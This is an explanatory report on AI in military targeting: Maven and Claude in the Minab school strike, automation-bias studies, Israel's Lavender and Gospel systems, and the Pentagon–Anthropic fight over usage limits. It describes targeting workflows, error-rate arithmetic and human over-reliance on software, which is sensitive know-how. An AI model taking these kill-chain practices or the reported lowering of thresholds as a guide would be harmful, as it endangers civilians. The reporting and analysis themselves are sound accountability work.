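Claude, Anthropic's language model, runs inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, describes a modest role in which Claude reads and summarises documents. Military Times reported that it also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools screen incoming data first so that analysts can concentrate on verification. He would not name the tools, according to Jewish World Review.

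The Pentagon calls the steps from intelligence to strike the "kill chain". For a fixed site, it starts when intelligence analysts record in the military's main database what the site is. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list that Central Command has built up over decades. Before a campaign, planners load candidate sites into Maven, which helps them sort the sites by the aims of the operation and choose weapons. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers recheck the targets. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images in fine detail. A commander then approves the strike and a crew fires. Albergotti's sources described the list and the late review as normal practice, but did not know whether anyone had asked for the image check at Minab.

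Every later step depends on the first entry in the database. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct the main database, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A wrong entry will therefore reach a launch crew unless someone checks it against the site's current state.

### From the school wall to the launch

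The site had changed about a decade before the strike. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reported. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Anyone can check this evidence without relying on an anonymous source, so this part of the account is well supported.

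What happened inside the US military is less certain. Officials said that an American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites the New York Times as reporting that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, which show a playground by 2018. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or it may be that nobody studied them closely.

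In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Planners loaded the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

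Planners have no reason to hurry when the target is a fixed building. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets chosen in advance is different from rushing in the middle of a battle, especially when the attacker chooses when the war starts.

The Biden administration built up Pentagon teams for "civilian harm mitigation" after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped where civilians lived, worked or studied near a target, estimated who would be there and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one.

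Officials in the inquiry said that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, so they depended on having people to do them and commanders who asked for them.

It's unclear whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist who relied on the main database would have seen a naval base. But someone ordered to map the civilians nearby would have had a reason to check a recent satellite image or search the web, and either would probably have revealed the school.

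### The part that AI played

Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting the software to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence on a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contracts don't promise.

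Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error because it can take in far more information than they can. His article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike and six months before the inquiry's officials spoke to Bloomberg. Even Jack Shanahan, the article's main named source and the first director of Project Maven, warned that people might rely on machine outputs and skip critical review.

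These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both begin with an outdated record that people had failed to correct. Neither claims that software decided by itself to attack a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no reporting establishes this. They disagree about how Maven affected the people who should have caught the error.

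Armed forces could make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Targeters had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error lacked the embassy's new address. A stale record was therefore enough to cause a disaster at Minab whether or not anyone used Maven. The case against Maven is that it made the disaster more likely. If software turns hours of work into minutes, it also leaves less time for someone to notice the playground. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, similarly says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

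Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, and Central Command confirms that it used AI tools in the campaign. The claims about the 2019 note, the over-reliance on Maven and the missing civilian-harm review, however, depend on anonymous officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry. CNN and The Intercept had already heard in March that the coordinates were out of date. But nobody has published what Maven displayed about the school, who looked at it or for how long. The military may not always keep such records. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular airstrikes.

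### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows why the number of targets matters. The review times and error rates below are invented, since the military has published none. Suppose one person reviews each of 1,000 targets and each reviewer works a single 12-hour shift.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

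A second, independent review would double every figure.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are stale. A list of 1,000 targets will then contain 10 wrong ones on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance would reach 50 per cent only if no more than about one record in 1,440 were stale. Reviewers who caught eight errors out of ten would still leave two wrong targets in every thousand on average. O'Connor reports that the campaign reached 13,000 targets within a month. At the same rates, about 26 of them would be wrong. Many of these would be empty sheds or abandoned barracks, but some could be schools.

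Central Command built the list over decades, so it could have spread those hours over years. That helps only if someone regularly rechecks old entries, and nobody had corrected the entry for Minab. Software might also reduce the work. If a program picked out the 50 most doubtful targets, two hours of human attention to each would take 100 hours instead of 2,000, but the result would depend on whether the program picked the right 50.

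### Evidence on automation bias

Experiments on automation bias bear on whether the officials' explanation is plausible. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also made a difference.

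The participants were ordinary adults with no lives at stake, while Central Command's staff are trained professionals, so the effects may differ in size among the staff. The pattern is still worrying for a program that the Pentagon is spreading quickly through every service, since many new users will know only a little about AI.

The experiment also tested a slightly different mistake from the one at Minab. Psychologists distinguish between following a machine's wrong advice and failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning. If the officials are right, staff at Central Command made the second kind of mistake, taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that somebody or something had checked the data. Such mistakes may be harder to prevent, because nothing appears on the screen for a careful person to question.

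In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared organisations, including the Army, whose Patriot air-defence system shot down the British Tornado in 2003, and the Navy, which uses the Aegis air-defence system. They found that the Army had leaned towards trusting the automation, while the Navy's doctrine and training kept its crews more firmly in charge. They concluded that putting a person in the loop does not by itself prevent errors. The comparison rests on a few cases, but it suggests that commanders can reduce automation bias through training.

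Distrust of machines can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them.

A system's confidence rating may not help users decide when to trust it. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said in 2021 that an experimental targeting program had been correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Military Times reported that he blamed the training data. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are for image recognition and are weak evidence of how well Maven handles old records.

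### Somalia before and after Maven

The monitoring group Airwars has tried to measure what happened to civilians after an earlier version of Maven arrived in a war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had already been recording alleged American strikes there for years, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

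| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, partly because there were more strikes and partly because the average number of civilians killed per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19 or so.

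Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But in March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have produced the same increase without AI.

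The number of strikes in which the military used Maven is classified, so outsiders cannot separate those strikes from the rest. A few very deadly attacks could also have skewed the averages. The study therefore does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths. It is evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer, because a large improvement in precision should have reduced deaths per strike unless the looser rules offset it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

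Shabibi also describes one attack in which AI's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, a farm worker named Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided it was a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

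### Who has answered for Minab

A week after the strike, Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. By 11 March, officials had told Turse that the military had preliminarily attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". That week 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House members asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon would not answer in public, citing its investigation.

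Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand for the findings on 13 July. The next day Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the inquiry had been almost complete for months.

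On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) explains that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. This is compatible with the stale-record account, in which planners chose the building because they believed it was part of the base.

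The mission went further than Bloomberg's sources on two points. It reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. No American official has publicly confirmed this. If it is correct, planners not only relied on the old database entry but also failed to properly check a recent report. The mission also judged that US forces had acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

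Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. But the mission found no evidence of military use and called the school clearly identifiable as civilian.

The finding of recklessness matters because carelessness alone is rarely a war crime. However, "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, so any prosecution would in practice have to come from American authorities, who hold the evidence and have not published it.

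Central Command, however, has made dozens of changes to the software with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, The Yeshiva World reported in September. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies.

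These changes address the failure directly, and a program can compare thousands of sites with recent images faster than any team could. Palantir built such a check within months, which suggests that it was feasible before the war and weakens any claim that the military did everything it could to verify its targets. But Maven still can't correct the main database, so the next planner to use a stale entry may have to rely on a warning. Staff who expected too much of Maven in February now have more reason to trust it, and they may check less themselves. Nobody has published how many stale records the new tools miss.

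*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon was using AI in place of the specialists it had cut. Software can do some of their work, such as mapping nearby schools and clinics, but it has no authority to object when a commander wants to go ahead. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the effects of operations afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

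According to the article in Foreign Policy In Focus, there is still no rule requiring the military to pause, submit to an independent audit or publish an account after an incident on this scale. On 1 September an American strike killed five civilians during a wedding in Kuhestak, 31 miles south of Minab. The US said it had wanted to hit a nearby communications tower. Vice President JD Vance said the government would investigate, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign of an inquiry. Whether AI played any part in that strike is unknown.

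Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". On 26 November, almost nine months after the Minab strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so the public cannot tell whether the Pentagon has held any commander responsible. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report from January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses of Congress.

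## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that commanders in the Gaza war knew a targeting program made mistakes, estimated how many, and chose to accept them, whereas officials traced the Minab strike to a record that nobody had corrected. The war began after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of what the officers say. The officers and the IDF agree that people approved the strikes, so the case tests whether formal human approval is enough to govern AI in targeting.

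### Gospel and Lavender

The IDF used two decision-support systems, one of which, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), deals with buildings and other objects. In an explainer updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Gospel as a tool that combines separate sets of data and suggests objects with a possible military link for an analyst to examine. The army first used it in operations in 2021. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew site Local Call, drew attention to the number of targets Gospel could generate. +972 is an Israeli-Palestinian magazine whose writers call the war a genocide. Also in November 2023, the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

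In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their legal study of Lavender, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how the program works. Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belong to a militant group or are close to one. It draws on phone records, location data, camera footage, payments and family ties. Rehak says it uses "positive-unlabeled learning", in which developers give a program examples of known militants and a much larger population whose status nobody has recorded, and the program looks for people who resemble the known militants. Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

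Who the program flags depends as much on its training examples as on the cutoff score. A source who worked with the data scientists told +972 that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. A program trained on rescue workers as examples of militants will tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

### The April 2024 account

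*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. According to the report, the army had previously allowed strikes on militants in their homes only when they were senior. Officers built the case against each one by hand, which was possible with a list of a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be struck at home. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

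According to the sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without looking at the raw intelligence behind them. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The air force often bombed him there, and used unguided bombs on junior men to save the expensive guided ones.

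One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. Hearing a voice on the phone was usually enough. B. described himself as a "stamp of approval". Listening for a male voice could not catch what B. said was the most common mistake, which occurred when a Hamas member had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. One source said the limit in the first weeks was 20 for each junior militant, while another said 15. For a few senior militant commanders, the army accepted more than 100. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five at one point, which made it hard to attack them at home with their families, and later rose again. On days when officers ran out of names, they lowered the score needed to make someone a target. Another source said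 he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

People, not Lavender, defined a Hamas operative, set the score, shortened the check and fixed the number of acceptable deaths. Their superiors were pressing them for more targets, and the pressure may have started at the top. Citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, or more than 400 a day.

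Four of Abraham's six sources gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second figure comes from B. alone. One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with others' statements that the army approved Lavender's lists after two weeks and widened their use later. Abraham's account is therefore more reliable on the method than on how long the army used it or how many strikes came from it.

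### The army's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. According to an IDF explainer, an analyst must examine each suggested target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike after weighing the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm in that case.

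In much of this reply, the army denies that its tools select targets by themselves, but Abraham's sources did not claim this and agreed that officers approved the targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The army and the six anonymous officers contradict each other about how carefully analysts checked names and whether anyone weighed civilian harm case by case. On both points the army mostly cites its directives, while the officers describe what they did. Staff may ignore a sound directive under pressure, and the officers may have seen unusual units or the worst weeks, so neither the directives nor the officers' accounts can establish how common the practices they describe were.

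The army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This part of its denial is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University the head of an army data science centre described a program that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the program in Gaza in May 2021. The program he described was more than a database, and he gave the lecture before the war made the subject controversial, though the army might argue that ranking people for an analyst differs from identifying them. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, which fits both accounts.

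### What a 10 per cent error rate means

On a list of 37,000 names, an error rate of 10 per cent means 3,700 people marked by mistake. The army measured that rate on a sample, so the rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95 per cent margin of error would put the number of mistakes between about 2,400 and 5,000.

The figure may also be too low for legal purposes. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and clerks. Such employees are generally civilians under the law of armed conflict, so a person correctly matched with Hamas could still be an unlawful target.

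The rate also changes with the score that commanders choose. Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, a small share of whom are militants. The table shows how the list changes as the program wrongly marks a larger share of everyone else, if there are 40,000 militants and the program finds 33,300 of them (90 per cent of 37,000). The number of militants and the rates are assumptions.

| Share of non-militants wrongly marked | People wrongly marked | Wrong names as a share of the list |
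|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | about 3,800 | 10% |
| 1 in 200 | 11,300 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 22,600 | 40% |

Even if a program wrongly marked only one civilian in a hundred, two-fifths of its list would be wrong. Lowering the threshold would also find some of the remaining militants, but at most 6,700 are left. B.'s account of officers lowering the threshold on slow days is therefore worrying. Unless staff took a new sample each time they lowered it, the 90 per cent figure no longer applied to the list they were using.

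The Israeli military could probably have spent longer checking each name. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the work would take 18,500 hours, or roughly 15 days for 100 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Skilled analysts were scarce and had other work, but the campaign against Gaza lasted far longer than 15 days. A source who defended the method told Abraham that it wasn't worth using an officer's time on a junior militant. If that was the reason for the short check, it was a judgement about priorities.

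The limits on civilian deaths show what commanders were reportedly willing to accept, and they can't be used to estimate how many people were killed in strikes on Lavender's targets. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham invites listeners to multiply 40,000 homes by 20 permitted deaths. The result, 800,000, is about 11 times the more than 72,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026. The army must have struck far fewer than 40,000 homes or killed far fewer than 20 civilians in most of those it struck, and probably both.

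### Evidence since 2024

Abraham has said that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant. The Guardian also reports that The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Associated Press confirmed that Israel used AI systems in the offensive and loosened its safeguards for civilians. These reports are good support for the general account, but weaker support for the claims about Lavender's error rate and the 20-second check.

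In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian that won a jury prize at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that 24 disguised soldiers and intelligence staff appear in the film and describe collateral damage limits of 20 civilians for one target and, in one case, 500.

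The army published a ten-page rebuttal of the documentary 'NAZA' on 1 October. It said that it had never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number", according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). It also said the film had confused permission to kill with a threshold for approval. By its account, a strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians has to go to a more senior commander, who can refuse it. The army said the real thresholds were "much lower" than the film's but did not give them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

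A threshold for senior approval is different from permission to strike, but the difference is smaller than it looks. If a strike below the threshold needs no senior approval, an officer in a strike room may well see the threshold as permission. Whether it was permission depends on whether the officer still had to weigh each case, and one of Abraham's sources said that a man who had worn a Hamas uniform could be bombed "even without special permission". The size of the threshold also matters, and the army could settle that by publishing old figures.

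The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* makes good criticisms of the film's evidence. Only one interviewee supports the claim about 500 deaths, and the witnesses discuss different subjects, so 24 interviews are not 24 confirmations. The filmmakers also didn't put their allegations to the army before release. The Guardian replied that its reporting drew on more than 100 sources and leaked classified documents, and that some witnesses had taken part in the final authorisation of strikes. The 500 figure is still the weakest of the main claims, while several separate investigations support the lower limits.

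### Whether seconds of approval count as control

B. had formal control over the decision because he could refuse a name, but his only basis for refusing was the sound of a voice. If his account is right, his approval was a formality that did not work as a check. Woodcock and Rehak go further and argue that using Lavender in this way leads to systematic breaches of the law. Ben Daniel argues that the law examines attacks one at a time, so once an army produces targets by the thousand, a lawful-looking file for each strike reveals little about the attacks as a whole.

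Other writers regard the tools as ordinary aids to intelligence work. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study group's paper, cites Gospel and Lavender as systems that help with "high-precision targeting" but does not discuss the officers' testimony. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* gives a fuller defence, based on the procedure around the tools. It argues that estimating civilian deaths is a legal duty meant to let commanders change the weapon, warn people or cancel the strike, and that intelligence officers produce these estimates but do not make the final decision.

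Other armies also set casualty thresholds, so having one is not evidence of bad governance, but the numbers differ. An American general who helped to run the air war against Islamic State said in 2021 that the threshold for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission for a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army allowed that many for a foot soldier.

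The defenders are right that rules of engagement drove much of the killing. B. said that in the first week the army attacked "almost without considering collateral damage", and that was before it approved Lavender's lists. So Ben Daniel probably goes too far in claiming that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. But the army also needed names to apply its permissive rules to, and Lavender listed tens of thousands of junior men, while officers working by hand could build cases against a few dozen commanders.

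Control may also have moved up the chain of command. A commander who tests a program and sets the cut-off score and the limit on civilian deaths has made a decision about force, perhaps more calmly than a tired junior officer would. B. himself trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may be right that grieving analysts make worse errors, but nobody has published the analysts' error rate on the same names. The law also requires a judgement about the particular person under attack. A commander who approves a list with a known error rate has accepted that thousands of people on it are probably civilians, without knowing which ones. That may be defensible when choosing whom to investigate, but it is much harder to defend when choosing whom to bomb at home.

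### What outsiders cannot check

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It said that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Outsiders do not know how many strikes began with a name in Lavender, what score applied on a given day or how long analysts spent on each name. Abraham's podcast host says that +972 has revealed an internal intelligence database implying that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. Even if that figure is accurate, it covers the whole war, so it cannot be used to separate Lavender's errors from shelling, ground fighting or deliberate acceptance of civilian deaths.

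Israel could publish some of these records without exposing an informant. The median time analysts spent on a name, the dates when commanders changed the score and the results of any later samples would reveal little about how Israel gathers intelligence. The median time would also show whether B.'s 20 seconds was typical.

The army says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents and drawn lessons from them. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* adds that suspected violations can lead to disciplinary measures or criminal investigations. The seven points the army issued on 1 October do not mention whether any review examined Lavender, and there appears to have been no public inquiry into the program. Netanyahu has threatened to revoke the citizenship of Abraham and Szor.

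## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over usage limits

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from private companies, including Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Trump administration then tried to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every defence contractor. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the administration acted lawfully.

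### How contract terms came to govern military use

An AI company's usage policy sets conditions on what customers may do with its models. The fullest public account of Anthropic's policy for the military is Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to a looser policy than commercial customers did. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always barred the two uses later in dispute.

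This clause went further than the department's own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems but does not forbid them. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine records that an agency may lawfully obtain one at a time into a detailed picture of millions of people's lives.

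The clause was hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has deployed it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Its real power was to refuse the next contract or withhold the next model.

For two years the department did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its chief AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

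### From negotiation to blacklist

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand general policy in his January 2026 strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Between December and March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's AI. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier if it preferred one.

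Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

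Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Boise State Public Radio, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began the following day.

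Agencies outside the dispute also complied, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the housing finance regulator. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic protested in a public statement that the government had never before publicly applied such a label to an American company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

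Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael's memorandum had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side could fairly claim

The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president or members of Congress, but not the head of a software company. If Anthropic may bar autonomous weapons, another supplier could bar support for an ally it dislikes, and an elected government would then need a company's consent to carry out its own policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).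 Thayer (2026) made a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical software that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what the software will do.

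As an example, Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but requiring a phone call for an exception is still a bad arrangement for air defence, because an officer under missile attack can't wait for someone to answer.

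Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing the limits of its product. A manufacturer can say that its parachute is unsafe above a certain weight without claiming authority over the soldiers who use it. Language models can make mistakes that their developers did not foresee, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

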